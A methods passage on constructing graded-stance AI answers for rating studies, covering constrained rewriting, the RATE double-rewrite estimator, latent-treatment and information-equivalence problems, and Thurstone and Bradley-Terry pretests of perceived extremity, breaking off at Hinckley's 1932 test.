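Researchers can prevent many side effects by limiting which words a model may change. When they need freer rewriting, they can try to estimate how much of a difference in ratings comes from the rewriting itself, but the best-known method relies on assumptions that changes in stance may often break. Even a perfect edit can affect what readers believe about things that aren't in the text.

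### Limiting what the model can change

The safest way to keep a passage constant is to keep the model from rewriting it. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes such a method for changing the opinion in a sentence. A program separates the words that express the opinion from the rest of the sentence. A model rewrites only those words, for instance from "lasts all day" to "drains quickly", and the program puts the sentence back together.

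In the answer on the four-day week, the reasons and the concession about hospitals and shops would be locked. The model would see the whole answer but return only a replacement for "seems to be the better standard". A person still has to read the result, because a locked passage can clash with the new wording.

A stricter method is a sentence template, in which the writer fills a gap with one of five prepared expressions, as in "A four-day week would [...] be the better standard". Templates are easy to check and to reuse for other issues. But participants who see the same sentence in several answers may guess what the study is about, so it helps to use two or three templates, each at every level.

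Neither method works well if the levels differ in policy position, because the answers then need new sentences. In that case the researcher can give the model a shared list of facts:

- Staff would have an extra day to rest.
- Teams could drop their least useful meetings.
- Hospitals and shops need people there every day.

The prompt would tell the model to use each fact once, in this order, and to add no other facts or reasons. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on making judge models more reliable, includes a similar prompt for shortening reviews, which tells the model to keep every fact, number, name and claim and add nothing new. The procedure accepts a rewrite only after preservation checks, with limits on length and word overlap. A researcher building a ladder needs such checks too, since models don't always obey even an instruction to correct only the grammar. Each fact also needs a word limit,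 because the model could otherwise emphasize some facts more than others, for example by writing forty words about rest and five about hospitals.

Finally, if a model writes the other levels from an original answer, it can also be told to rephrase the original without changing the strength of its stance, so that every text has been rewritten once. This doesn't help with changes that the model makes only at some levels, such as adding a disclaimer at level 5.

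### Rewriting an answer twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to correct for imperfect rewrites. Its aim is to measure how strongly reward models respond to a single attribute of an answer, such as length or sentiment. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers would not isolate the effect of length, because the long answers might also be better written.

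The quantity they wanted is the *average treatment effect*. If the attribute is stance intensity and has only two values, moderate and strong, it is

average of [*R*(strong version) − *R*(moderate version)],

where *R* is the score and the two versions of each answer are identical in everything but stance. Such perfect pairs don't exist, so a language model has to write the missing version of each answer.

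The obvious method is to compare the original with its rewrite, which gives the *single-rewrite estimate*. In RATE, the model also rewrites the rewrite back to where it started, and the *double-rewrite estimate* compares the two rewritten texts. Here is an invented example:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original moderate answer | 5.0 |
| Rewritten to be strong | 5.4 |
| Rewritten back to moderate | 5.8 |

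The stronger stance seems to raise the score by 0.4 in the single-rewrite estimate (5.4 − 5.0) but lower it by 0.4 in the double-rewrite estimate (5.4 − 5.8).

The original and the last version are both moderate, but their scores differ by 0.8. If their stance is the same, that difference must come from other changes, such as smoother sentences. The strong version presumably gained 0.8 from the same changes, which would have raised its score to 5.8. It scored only 5.4, so the stronger stance lowered its score by 0.4.

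If the original answer is strong, the model rewrites it to moderate and then back to strong. The estimated effect is the score of the restored strong version minus the score of the moderate one. The full method averages over many answers, since the result for any single answer may be due to chance. Making moderate answers stronger may lower approval more than making strong answers milder raises it, so Reber and colleagues also define a separate effect for each kind of original.

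### The two assumptions

The method depends on the off-target features that rewriting may change, such as grammar or length. Reber and colleagues make two assumptions about them:

1. **The errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.** On average, the model leaves the same off-target features behind whether it makes an answer stronger or milder.
2. **Their effect on the score is additive.** Smoother sentences, for example, add the same amount to a strong answer as to a moderate one.

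Under the second assumption, the score is a sum of two parts. Let *S* be the part that depends on stance (and on features that rewriting never changes, such as the topic), and let *E* be the part that depends on the features that rewriting may change. The three scores are then

- original: *S*(moderate) + *E*(original)
- strong rewrite: *S*(strong) + *E*(first rewrite)
- rewrite back: *S*(moderate) + *E*(second rewrite).

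Subtracting the original from the strong rewrite gives the single-rewrite estimate:

*S*(strong) − *S*(moderate) + *E*(first rewrite) − *E*(original).

The last two terms are the bias, and they don't cancel if rewriting tends to improve the text. The double-rewrite estimate is

*S*(strong) − *S*(moderate) + *E*(first rewrite) − *E*(second rewrite).

Under the first assumption, the last two terms are equal on average, so they cancel and only the effect of stance remains. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is then correct on average and approaches the true effect as the number of answers grows. They present the theorem to show that imperfect rewrites can work, and don't claim that the assumptions usually hold.

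### How well the correction worked

The clearest test measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which a reward model should ignore. Reber and colleagues added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o, which wrote the rewrites, corrected typos without being asked.

One of these reviews, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and that version scored −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would mean that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across the whole collection, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the share of typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

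Two other tests show less of a difference:

- **Length.** In place of a reward model, the researchers used a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive, which should not depend on length. They made length and sentiment overlap more and more, until all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the overlap grew.
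- **Helpfulness.** In 5,148 answers from a public dataset, the researchers made helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex as well. Both rewriting estimates stayed almost constant, and the double-rewrite estimate was the steadier of the two. The true effect is unknown here, so this test shows stability rather than accuracy.

Rewriting twice therefore seems to matter most when the originals have faults that the model repairs. Answers from current models have few typos, so the correction might be smaller for them than for human drafts. This guess is cheap to check, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 reviews.

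### When strengthening has its own side effects

Typos suit the method because a model corrects them whichever way it is rewriting. Stance may not be so convenient. Suppose that the model adds insults whenever it makes an answer stronger and removes them when it makes the answer milder again, and that the insults cost 0.3 points. The same three scores could then come about like this:

| | Original moderate answer | Strong rewrite | Rewrite back to moderate |
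|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Smoother sentences | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Insults | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Stronger stance | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

The double-rewrite estimate is still −0.4, but only −0.1 of it is due to stance. A researcher couldn't tell this from the three scores. If the model had left the insults in when it rewrote the answer back, both rewritten versions would contain them and their effect would cancel out.

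Stance rewrites are likely to break the first assumption in this way because the easiest changes that strengthen an answer differ from the easiest ones that weaken it. A model can strengthen an answer with extra arguments or harsher words, and weaken it with hedges or an objection. Pauli and colleagues found that models also tended to write more when increasing persuasive language and less when reducing it.

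Some evidence suggests that direction matters for other attributes too. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a judge model scored the quality of rewrites from 1 to 10. Ordinary rewrites averaged 9.38 when the task was to add an attribute and 7.97 when it was to remove one. The gap was smaller with a second judge model (9.44 and 8.43). A rewriting method guided by evidence also narrowed the gap (9.60 and 9.32 with the first judge), so better instructions may reduce the problem. These scores measure overall quality, so they don't show which off-target features changed.

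The number of rewrites can matter as well as the direction. The proof assumes that the side effects of the second rewrite are a fresh draw from the same distribution as those of the first. But if a second round of polishing improves the text further, the version rewritten back to moderate has an unfair advantage. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the strong rewrite with a moderate version that the model has also rewritten only once, although the model may change the text less when told to keep the same strength.

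It does less harm if the second assumption fails. Suppose smoother sentences add 0.8 to a moderate answer but only 0.5 to a strong one. The effect of stance on the unpolished original would then be −0.1, because 5.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 5.4. The estimate of −0.4 would still be right for polished answers, which are the kind AI systems usually give.

### Using RATE for a ladder with human raters

Reber and colleagues proved their result for attributes with two values and tested it on reward models and a classifier. Extending it to five levels and human ratings needs separate evidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* partly covers this extension, since it used the RATE protocol to produce pairs of answers with more or less of a feature such as jargon and had people judge them. But its purpose was to compare human preferences with those of reward models, not to test whether rewriting errors cancel for human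 raters.

**Each new level needs its own rewrite back to the original level.** If the original is at level 3, the model writes versions at levels 1, 2, 4 and 5, then rewrites each of them back to level 3. That makes nine texts per question, counting the original, or 180 for 20 questions. The effect of level 5 compared with level 3 is the rating of the level-5 text minus the rating of the text rewritten from it back to level 3. The first assumption has to hold for each of the four pairs of levels.

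The four texts rewritten back to level 3 also provide a check. If the one that came back from level 5 gets much lower ratings than the others, the model probably failed to remove something it had added, such as an insult. Equal ratings are less informative, because insults that the model added and then removed would not affect these ratings.

**The second rewrite has to return the answer to its original level.** In one of the samples that Reber and colleagues published, the original answer called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup, though its label in the data was "negative". The positive rewrite called the soup wonderful, and the rewrite back to negative called it disappointing. The reward model scored the three versions 0.100, 0.102 and 0.051. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore close to zero, while the double-rewrite estimate is about +0.05, probably because the last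 version was far more negative than the original. With only two labels, both of those versions count as negative. On a ladder of graded strengths, a "moderate" answer could likewise come back very mild, so readers have to confirm its level.

Reber and colleagues also found that some texts had no clear sentiment to reverse. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes and then rewrote it back, the final version described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". A purely factual sentence in an answer has no stance to strengthen, so the prompt should tell the model to leave such sentences unchanged.

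**Human ratings need a larger sample.** A person who read all three versions of an answer would recognise them, so each version needs different raters, and their ratings will vary. If ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of 1.5, a study needs about 220 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 on one question. Averaging over many questions would make a small difference easier to detect.

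**Rewriting may not change every rating by the same amount.** An answer already rated 6.8 out of 7 can gain little from smoother sentences. Opponents of the policy may also care less about polish than supporters do. The researcher can estimate the effect of rewriting separately for supporters and opponents, and should avoid questions on which most ratings are close to either end of the scale.

For most sets of graded answers, locking the passages that should stay the same is better than correcting for changes afterwards. When the levels need free rewriting, rewriting answers to another level and back is more useful as a test on a small sample. If the result differs greatly from the original, the rewriting itself may be affecting ratings.

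### Measuring the other features

Another option is to let the answers differ in several ways, measure the differences and adjust for them. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) explains when this works. A *latent treatment* is a feature, such as the tone of a message, that a researcher can change only by changing the text. Even if researchers assign texts to readers at random, the feature may occur together with other features of the text that affect readers' responses.

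Their article gives an invented example in which negative campaign adverts lower turnout by 8 percentage points on average. The negative adverts also differ from the others in how often they focus on policy, which also affects turnout. A simple comparison therefore gives a drop of 10.7 points, even though every voter saw a randomly chosen advert.

The simple comparison is safe if the unmeasured features are unrelated to the feature of interest or have no effect on responses. If neither is true, the researcher can measure the other features and include them in the analysis. Suppose that level-5 answers have an average approval of 60 out of 100 and contain four arguments on average, while level-3 answers have an average approval of 62 and contain three. If each argument adds 3 points, the level-5 answers would have scored 57 with three arguments, so the stronger stance lowers approval by 5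 points rather than 2.

This calculation is possible only if the number of arguments also varies within each level. If every level-5 answer has four arguments and every level-3 answer has three, no analysis can separate the two effects. Fong and Grimmer call this *aliasing*. They reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals and found 29 survey experiments that used text in this way. Of these, 66% had a possible aliasing problem and 97% used a single text for each condition.

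Their own experiment shows the advantage of having many versions. Americans rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the United States should help protesters in Hong Kong. Some participants read about an earlier US commitment to Hong Kong, which the researchers described in 100 different ways. Reading about the commitment raised agreement by 5.2 points among 1,983 people in 2019 and by 2.7 points among 2,072 people in 2020.

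Someone could object that the texts about the commitment also mentioned dates more often, and that old dates might make the commitment seem more important. Because the texts varied, Fong and Grimmer could measure the mentions of dates afterwards and adjust for them. The estimates fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5 points, and there was no need to run the experiment again. (A later section considers how many texts each level of a ladder needs.)

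Researchers shouldn't adjust for a feature that is part of the treatment. Fong and Grimmer, for example, regard a negative tone as part of what makes an advert negative. But their other study shows that it can be hard to decide whether a feature is part of the treatment. On a scale from −200 to 200, Democrats rated Donald Trump's tweets attacking the media or Hillary Clinton about 45 points lower than tweets without such attacks. Adjusting for positive sentiment reduced the difference to 34 points. Someone who considers negativity part of an attack would prefer the unadjusted figure.

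The same choice arises when a strong answer contains insults. If the ladder is meant to vary emotional language, adjusting for insults would remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

Researchers can adjust only for features they have thought of. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose using the internal representation of the model that generated the texts to account for the features researchers have missed. This requires a model whose internal representation the researcher can read, usually an open-weight one.

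### What readers infer from a perfect edit

Suppose an editor adds "Without question" to an answer about the minimum wage and changes nothing else. Readers may now assume that economists agree on the issue, or that the company behind the AI system told it to take sides. Neither claim is in the text, so comparing the two versions wouldn't reveal that readers had made these assumptions.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey studied such inferences in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018). Two versions of a text are *information equivalent* if they lead readers to the same beliefs about everything except the feature of interest. If they are not, a difference in responses might come from the other beliefs.

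In the main experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, 3,080 Americans read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. The text said that the country either was or was not a democracy, and participants said whether they would support attacking it. They also answered questions about ten background features, such as the country's region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. In the basic version, changing whether the country was a democracy affected beliefs about all ten. For example, people who read that it was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich and mostly Christian. The researchers explain this as reasonable guesswork, since these features often go together in the real world.

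They tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask readers to think in the abstract | The situation isn't about a specific country. | No clear improvement |
| State the background facts | The text describes the country's trade and alliances. | Helped with the stated facts and closely related ones |
| Describe a chance event that decides the feature | The country is still a democracy only because its president survived a shooting. | Helped most, though not completely |

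For AI answers, the first result suggests that telling participants to "judge only the text" may not be enough. A researcher could tell everyone that the same AI system wrote all the answers and that the user had asked for its opinion, if that is true. Such background facts should be few and believable. Dafoe and colleagues warn that adding details can make a scenario implausible and can even strengthen some inferences. For example, if their scenario were set in the Middle East, readers might draw firmer conclusions about the country's religion from whether it was a democracy.

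The chance event is easy to imitate, because the study really does assign answers at random. Participants could read: "We prepared five versions of this answer, from cautious to very firm. A computer chose one of them for you, and each was equally likely." They would then have less reason to treat the firmness of the answer as a clue about the AI system. The text should state the odds. In another of the experiments, which described a lottery for childcare places, some differences in beliefs remained, possibly because the text didn't say how likely people were to win.

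The statement also has a drawback, since it reveals what the study varies and may lead people to compare their answer with versions they haven't seen. Fong and Grimmer add that such chance events are often impossible to build into a text, and that they don't solve the separate problem of differences in the text itself.

Whether participants' inferences about the company are a problem depends on what the researcher wants to know. A company choosing how firmly its chatbot should write would want to include these inferences, because real users will make them too. A researcher who wants to know whether people dislike firm wording in itself has to keep beliefs about the company constant. To check whether those beliefs differ, the researcher can ask participants about facts that the answer could not have changed, such as what instructions the company gave the system beforehand, and compare the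 replies across levels of firmness.

A study can also serve both purposes by giving the statement about random choice to only half of the participants. If firm answers lose 8 points of approval without the statement and 3 points with it, participants' inferences about the system could account for up to 5 of the 8 points. Some of that difference may instead come from participants knowing that other versions exist.

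## How do human panels measure perceived extremity before the study?

Before the main study, the researcher runs a pretest in which a separate panel judges how strong the answers sound. The pretest is needed because an editor who changes "seems to be" to "is beyond doubt" knows which answer should sound stronger, but not how much stronger readers will find it. The panel can sort the answers into piles, rate them one at a time or compare them in pairs. All three methods come from research on attitudes and political texts, so applying them to AI answers written at graded strengths is an extrapolation.

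### Sorting into piles

In 1928 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in *Attitudes Can Be Measured*, proposed a way to place written opinions along a line so that equal distances look like equal differences in opinion. His method of equal-appearing intervals used 80 to 100 statements, eleven piles and 200 to 300 judges. A year later Thurstone and Chave, in *The Measurement of Attitude*, described a full application, on attitudes to the church:

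1. They collected opinions from people and publications and edited them into 130 short statements. They left some flawed statements in, to see whether the method would expose them.
2. Each judge sorted the statements, printed on slips of paper, into eleven piles lettered A to K. Pile A was for the highest appreciation of the church, F for neutral statements and K for the strongest depreciation. The other eight piles had no description.
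3. Of the 341 people who did the sorting, Thurstone and Chave excluded 41 who had put 30 or more statements in one pile, which suggested carelessness or a misunderstanding.
4. For each statement they calculated the median position on a scale from 0 (most favourable) to 11 (most hostile). Half of the remaining 300 judges placed the statement below this point and half above it. They also calculated the spread, the width of the range that contains the middle half of the judgements.
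5. They chose 45 statements for the final scale, four from each of the eleven intervals and one from the hostile extreme, and preferred statements with a low spread.

The judges sorted the statements without giving their own opinions of the church. Thurstone and Chave assumed that supporters and opponents would sort them alike. That assumption is examined in the next section.

Here are four of the statements, three of them paraphrased:

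| Statement | Position | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| The church is absolutely needed to overcome selfishness. | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| "I don't believe church-going will do anyone any harm." | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| The church is good for the uneducated but has no value for the educated. | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| I can worship God better outdoors than in church. | 6.9 | 1.7 |

The last two statements have almost the same position, but the judges disagreed far more about the one that praises the church for some people and dismisses it for others. Thurstone and Chave found that such double-barrelled statements were usually ambiguous. An AI answer that makes a firm recommendation and then concedes a serious objection may have the same problem, which the median alone would not reveal, because some readers will rate it by the recommendation and others by the objection.

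The statement about harm had a low spread, meaning that judges agreed on its position, but Thurstone and Chave still rejected it because agreeing with it revealed little about a person's attitude. When they asked a second group of 300 people which statements they agreed with, people with very different attitudes to the church accepted this one. A researcher can run a similar check by also asking a few readers for approval ratings. If readers who hold the same opinion give very different approval ratings to two answers with the same position, something other than stance is probably affecting their ratings.

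Thurstone and Chave left most piles without labels because they wanted judges to make the steps between piles look equal, and describing every pile would have determined the steps for them. But the printed instructions only told judges to arrange the statements by degree of appreciation or depreciation, and never mentioned equal steps. Anyone who copies the method should add an instruction to make the steps look equal.

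The end piles can also hide differences between extreme statements. More than half of the judges put one very favourable statement in pile A, the last pile at that end, so its median lay inside that pile and Thurstone and Chave had to estimate it by extending the curve. Similarly, two candidates for level 5 could end up in the same pile even if readers see a clear difference between them. It helps to include one answer more extreme than any the study will use, because readers then have a reason to keep the last pile for it.

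Sorting 130 one-sentence statements took about 45 minutes. At 240 words a minute, twenty 150-word answers would take about 13 minutes just to read, so sorting is practical for one or two issues per reader.

### Rating one answer at a time

Most researchers would probably start with a 0–100 slider, using the scale of perceived extremity from the first section. It is quick, it places each answer relative to neutral, and a reader can rate one answer without seeing the others. Participants in the main study may also see only one answer per question, in which case the panel's judgement is close to the one they will make.

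However, different readers use a slider differently. One may give a strong answer 70 and keep 100 for fanatics, while another gives the same answer 95. Many will choose round numbers, and a reader who has given the first strong answer 100 has no room for a stronger one. The researcher could label more points on the slider, but then the labels would set the distances, as with the piles. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* cites older research on measurement for a more general objection, that people are poorly equipped to judge single items precisely.

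### Comparing answers in pairs

A simpler task is to read two answers and choose the stronger one. Thurstone explained in 1928 how to use such choices to estimate how far apart statements are. Suppose that 90% of judges call statement *a* more militaristic than statement *b*, but only 60% call it more militaristic than statement *c*. Then *a* must be closer to *c* than to *b*. If two statements express the same attitude, the judges should split about evenly.

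The Bradley-Terry model, which the first section introduced for reward models, turns these percentages into scores. Here the probability that a reader picks answer *i* as stronger than answer *j* is

1 / (1 + exp(−[*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ])),

where *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ are the two answers' scores. Only the gap between the scores matters:

| Gap between scores | Readers who pick the higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|
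| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.75 | 68% |
| 1.5 | 82% |
| 3.0 | 95% |

In Thurstone's example, 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.4 and 90% to a gap of ln(90/10), or 2.2. Software fits the scores to all the readers' choices at once, so two answers that nobody compared directly still get a gap, as long as other answers connect them.

The method needs some disagreement among readers. If every reader picks the level-5 answer over all the others, the best-fitting score for level 5 is infinite, and the researcher learns only that it is the strongest. Thurstone and Chave similarly warned that, in sorting, a set without neutral statements might break into two parts. The remedy is to add answers of intermediate strength.

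*A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding* (Carlson and Montgomery, 2017) introduces a system for having online workers compare political texts. Carlson and Montgomery validated it on advertisements for US Senate candidates and State Department reports on human rights. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the workers' comparisons gave more reliable measurements than experts' direct ratings.

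This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether comparisons are better for a ladder. In the data that Licht and colleagues describe, workers compared each advertisement with about 20 others on average, so some of the advantage may come from the number of judgements rather than the format. Campaign advertisements also differ in many obvious ways, while neighbouring answers on a ladder may differ by one word. *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) also reports that comparisons did better, but it tested them against a majority vote on labels rather than a slider.

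Comparing every pair of answers takes more judgements than rating each answer once. Five answers make 10 pairs and 20 make 190, because *n* answers make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Researchers with many answers can have readers compare only some of the pairs. They can also combine comparisons with direct judgements. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* did this with more than 1,500 crowdworkers, who judged directly which arguments were political and made comparisons to establish their relative order.

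Comparing nearly identical answers side by side can also exaggerate the differences that participants in the main study will perceive. If only one answer contains "clearly", a reader who sees both will spot the word and pick that answer as the more extreme. Someone who reads that answer alone may never notice the word.

The most sensible way to build a ladder of certainty is to have readers compare answers to select the levels, then have new readers rate the chosen answers one at a time. Comparisons are sensitive enough to rank similar answers, and single ratings show whether the differences remain when readers have nothing to compare an answer with.

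### Choosing the levels

Suppose a panel compares five answers on the four-day week that use the closing sentences from the first section, and the software sets the lowest score to 0. The scores in this example are invented.

| Working label | Key words | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | might, on balance, be | 0 | Keep as level 1 |
| Mild | would probably be | 0.9 | Keep as level 2 |
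| Moderate | would be | 1.4 | Drop |
| Strong | would clearly be | 1.5 | Keep as level 3 |
| Extreme | would, beyond any doubt, be | 3.0 | Keep as level 5 |

The answers are in the intended order, but the steps between them are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.5, so half of the range lies between the last two. A main study using these answers could produce a false threshold like the one in the first section.

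Readers would choose the 1.5 answer over the 1.4 answer only about 52% of the time. The researcher would need roughly 3,100 comparisons of this one pair to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference isn't due to luck. Even then, it would be too small to be useful, so these two answers are one level. ("Clearly" seems to add very little to a plain statement.)

Five evenly spaced levels from 0 to 3.0 would have scores of 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.0. Four of the existing answers are on or near these targets. The researcher can drop the 1.4 answer, which duplicates level 3, and write a new level 4 that scores about 2.25. Nobody can predict the score from the wording, so it helps to write two or three candidates, perhaps with "would certainly be" and "would undoubtedly be". The dropped answer may be useful as a second version of level 3 if the study uses several answers per level.

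The mild answer is 0.15 above its target. This may be measurement error with a panel of ordinary size, and trying to correct it could make the spacing worse. If the new answer is rated exactly at its target, the steps would be 0.9, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.75, which is even enough for most purposes.

### What the scores leave open

**The scores have no true zero.** Adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. In the example, the answer that scored 0 is only the mildest of the five, and the 3.0 answer isn't "twice as extreme" as the 1.5 answer. The same is true of the pile method, where Thurstone and Chave arbitrarily put zero at the favourable end.

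**The unit can change from one issue to another.** Suppose two ladders, one on abortion and one on free buses, both run from 0 to 3.0. Readers would have separated the top and bottom answers equally reliably on both issues, but the difference in opinion could be much greater on abortion. Thurstone's unit had a similar limit, since it was a tenth of the range that readers saw in one list of statements.

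The panel also affects the unit. Suppose careful readers prefer the top answer to the bottom one 95% of the time. If a fifth of the panel clicks at random, the top answer wins only 86% of the comparisons, and the apparent gap shrinks from 3.0 to 1.8. A gap of 0.75 shrinks proportionally less, to about 0.6. Careless readers can therefore distort the relative sizes of the steps as well as the overall range.

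**If two pairs of answers are equally easy to tell apart, that doesn't prove they are equally far apart in opinion.** For example, one proposal might set a $15 minimum wage for employers with at least 10,000 workers, and another might set it for employers with at least 9,000. Nearly every reader would identify the second as more far-reaching because its threshold is lower. The Bradley-Terry gap would therefore be huge, although hardly anyone would see a great difference in opinion.

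This problem is worst for ladders that vary the policy position, because readers can often settle those comparisons by logic. Sorting or single ratings should be better guides to spacing there, since readers have to judge the size of the difference. But Thurstone chose sorting because it took less work than comparisons, and he only hoped that experiments would show the units from the two methods to be proportional. He later wrote that he and Chave were "not at all sure" that their method was theoretically correct.

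### Anchor texts

*Anchor texts*, a few fixed texts that every panel judges along with the new ones, can narrow some of these gaps. In the example, the 1.5 and 3.0 answers can serve as anchors for the new level-4 answer. Suppose a second panel picks the new answer over the 1.5 answer 69% of the time and over the 3.0 answer 33% of the time. The new answer's position is then 1.5 + ln(69/31) ≈ 2.3 based on the lower anchor and 3.0 − ln(67/33) ≈ 2.3 based on the upper one, both close to the target of 2.25.

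If the two calculations had disagreed by much more than chance would explain, the second panel might have been using a different unit. The researcher can check this by also having the second panel compare the two anchors with each other. The first panel's scores imply that 82% of readers should pick the 3.0 answer, so a result of 65% would suggest that the two sets of scores don't belong on one scale.

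Anchors can also correct for the different ways in which people use a slider. Here two invented readers rate the same three texts:

| | Balanced anchor | Strong anchor | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Reader 2 | 50 | 90 | 70 |

Their ratings of the new answer differ by 10 points, but both readers place it halfway between the anchors. The researcher can report that position instead of the raw ratings. This assumes the two readers perceive the anchors alike, which may not be true if one strongly opposes the policy.

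A balanced anchor lets the researcher say how far each level is from an answer that takes neither side. This reference point is imperfect because readers may disagree about what is balanced.

Comparing strength of stance across issues is harder. Readers could compare an answer on abortion with one on free buses and say which takes the stronger stance on its own issue. This would put both ladders on one scale, but readers may pick the answer on the more heated issue. Unless a test shows that they can ignore how heated the issues are, it is safer to analyse each issue on its own scale.

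### The question readers answer

The question should be about the answer's position and not the reader's opinion of it. "How much do you agree with this answer?" would measure support for the four-day week. "How convincing is this answer?" would bring in its quality. Suitable questions would be:

- For a rating: "How extreme is the position that this answer takes on the four-day week, whether or not you agree with it?"
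- For a comparison: "Which answer takes the more extreme position in favour of the four-day week?"

In everyday speech "extreme" can be a criticism, so some readers may reserve it for views they dislike. Asking "Which answer is more strongly in favour of the four-day week?" avoids this. A small trial can show whether the wording changes how readers rank the answers.

Readers also need to know how to decide difficult cases. *labelR*, a software package that follows Carlson and Montgomery's method, includes an example task in which workers choose the more negative of two Senate advertisements. If both advertisements praise a candidate, workers must pick the less positive one. The instructions also rank "Bob is dishonest" as more negative than "Bob is too liberal", because the first attacks his character. Workers see practice pairs with explanations and then take a qualifying test.

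Such rules make readers more consistent, but readers also learn the researcher's definition from them. If the instructions for a ladder rank "beyond any doubt" above "clearly", the panel will probably confirm that order, and the result will be weak evidence of how untrained participants perceive the two phrases. The instructions can define the dimension and explain the task with examples from an unrelated issue, without ranking the words under test.

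### Order effects

Readers may favour the text on the left, or the one they read first. Suppose they pick the left-hand answer 55% of the time when two answers are equally strong. If the researcher always puts the answer written at the higher level on the left, this preference alone creates a gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.2, which is twice the gap between the 1.4 and 1.5 answers in the example. Showing each pair equally often in both arrangements balances this out.

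Order also matters, because a moderate answer may seem mild straight after an extreme one, and readers may become less careful towards the end. Each reader should therefore get the pairs, ratings or slips in a new random order. Thurstone and Chave advised judges to look over some randomly chosen slips before starting, to get an idea of the range. This helps with sorting but is unsuitable for single ratings, which are meant to show how an answer looks on its own.

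### How many readers?

The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, in different units for sorting and for comparisons. The sorting figures assume the average spread of 1.67 that Thurstone and Chave found in the 45 statements they selected. The comparison figures assume that the true gap between two neighbouring levels is 0.75 and that the researcher uses only direct comparisons of those two.

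| Judgements | Position of one answer in the piles | Gap between two neighbouring levels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.43 | ±0.59 |
| 100 | ±0.30 | ±0.42 |
| 200 | ±0.22 | ±0.30 |
| 300 | ±0.18 | ±0.24 |

Confirming the order of the levels takes far fewer comparisons than measuring the spacing between them. About 60 comparisons give an 80% chance of showing that a gap of 0.75 is not zero, but the estimate of that gap could easily be 0.3 or 1.2. Comparisons with the other levels add some precision, so the real margins would be a little smaller. But many judgements from the same reader provide less information than the same number from different readers, and the analysis should account for this.

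Thurstone and Chave checked their panel by calculating the positions of the 130 statements from the first 150 judges and again from all 300. The positions moved by only 0.07 of a pile on average. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the 300 included the first 150, but it suggests that doubling a panel of that size gains little.

A ladder on 20 questions would need 16,000 comparisons at 200 per neighbouring pair, or 20 each from 800 readers. If that is too expensive, cutting the number of questions is better than using a ladder with unknown spacing. The readers should come from the same population as the main study's participants, but nobody should take part in both.

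### Retesting after an edit

A pretest score applies only to the exact text that readers rated. If the researcher later shortens an answer, corrects a fact or removes an awkward phrase, new readers should rate the edited answer, along with its neighbours as anchors. Even an edit unrelated to stance calls for new ratings, because taking out a weak example may make the whole answer sound more certain.

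The final set needs a retest even if no answer has been edited. If the researcher writes three candidates for level 4 and keeps the one that scores closest to 2.25, that score may be close partly by chance, and a second measurement will probably be further from the target. Single ratings by new readers work best for this retest because they also give the positions from 0 to 100 that the researcher will later plot against approval. If the five answers are evenly spaced in the comparisons but their average single ratings are 60, 62, 63, 75 and 90, participants who see one answer each would hardly distinguish the three mildest levels, and the researcher should make those steps larger before the main study.

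## Do readers with opposing views place the same answer at the same strength?

Sorting statements into piles gives a usable scale only if supporters and opponents of a policy place the same text at roughly the same point. Thurstone made this a condition of validity in 1928. If 85% of militarists call statement A more militaristic than statement B, about 85% of pacifists should say so too. Otherwise the scale partly reflects the views of the people who sorted the statements. Thurstone treated agreement between the two groups as an assumption until someone could have each group build a scale from the same statements and compare the results.

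### Hinckley's test

Hinckley (1932), in *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale*, compared readers with opposing views on a heated subject, the social position of Black Americans. He recruited 850 students, 600 white and 250 Black, to sort 114 statements into eleven piles, from the lowest social position to the highest. Before sorting, each student marked which of six opinions came closest to their own. Hinckley used these replies to form a hostile and a favourable group of white students, leaving out the neutral ones. The Black students formed a third group.

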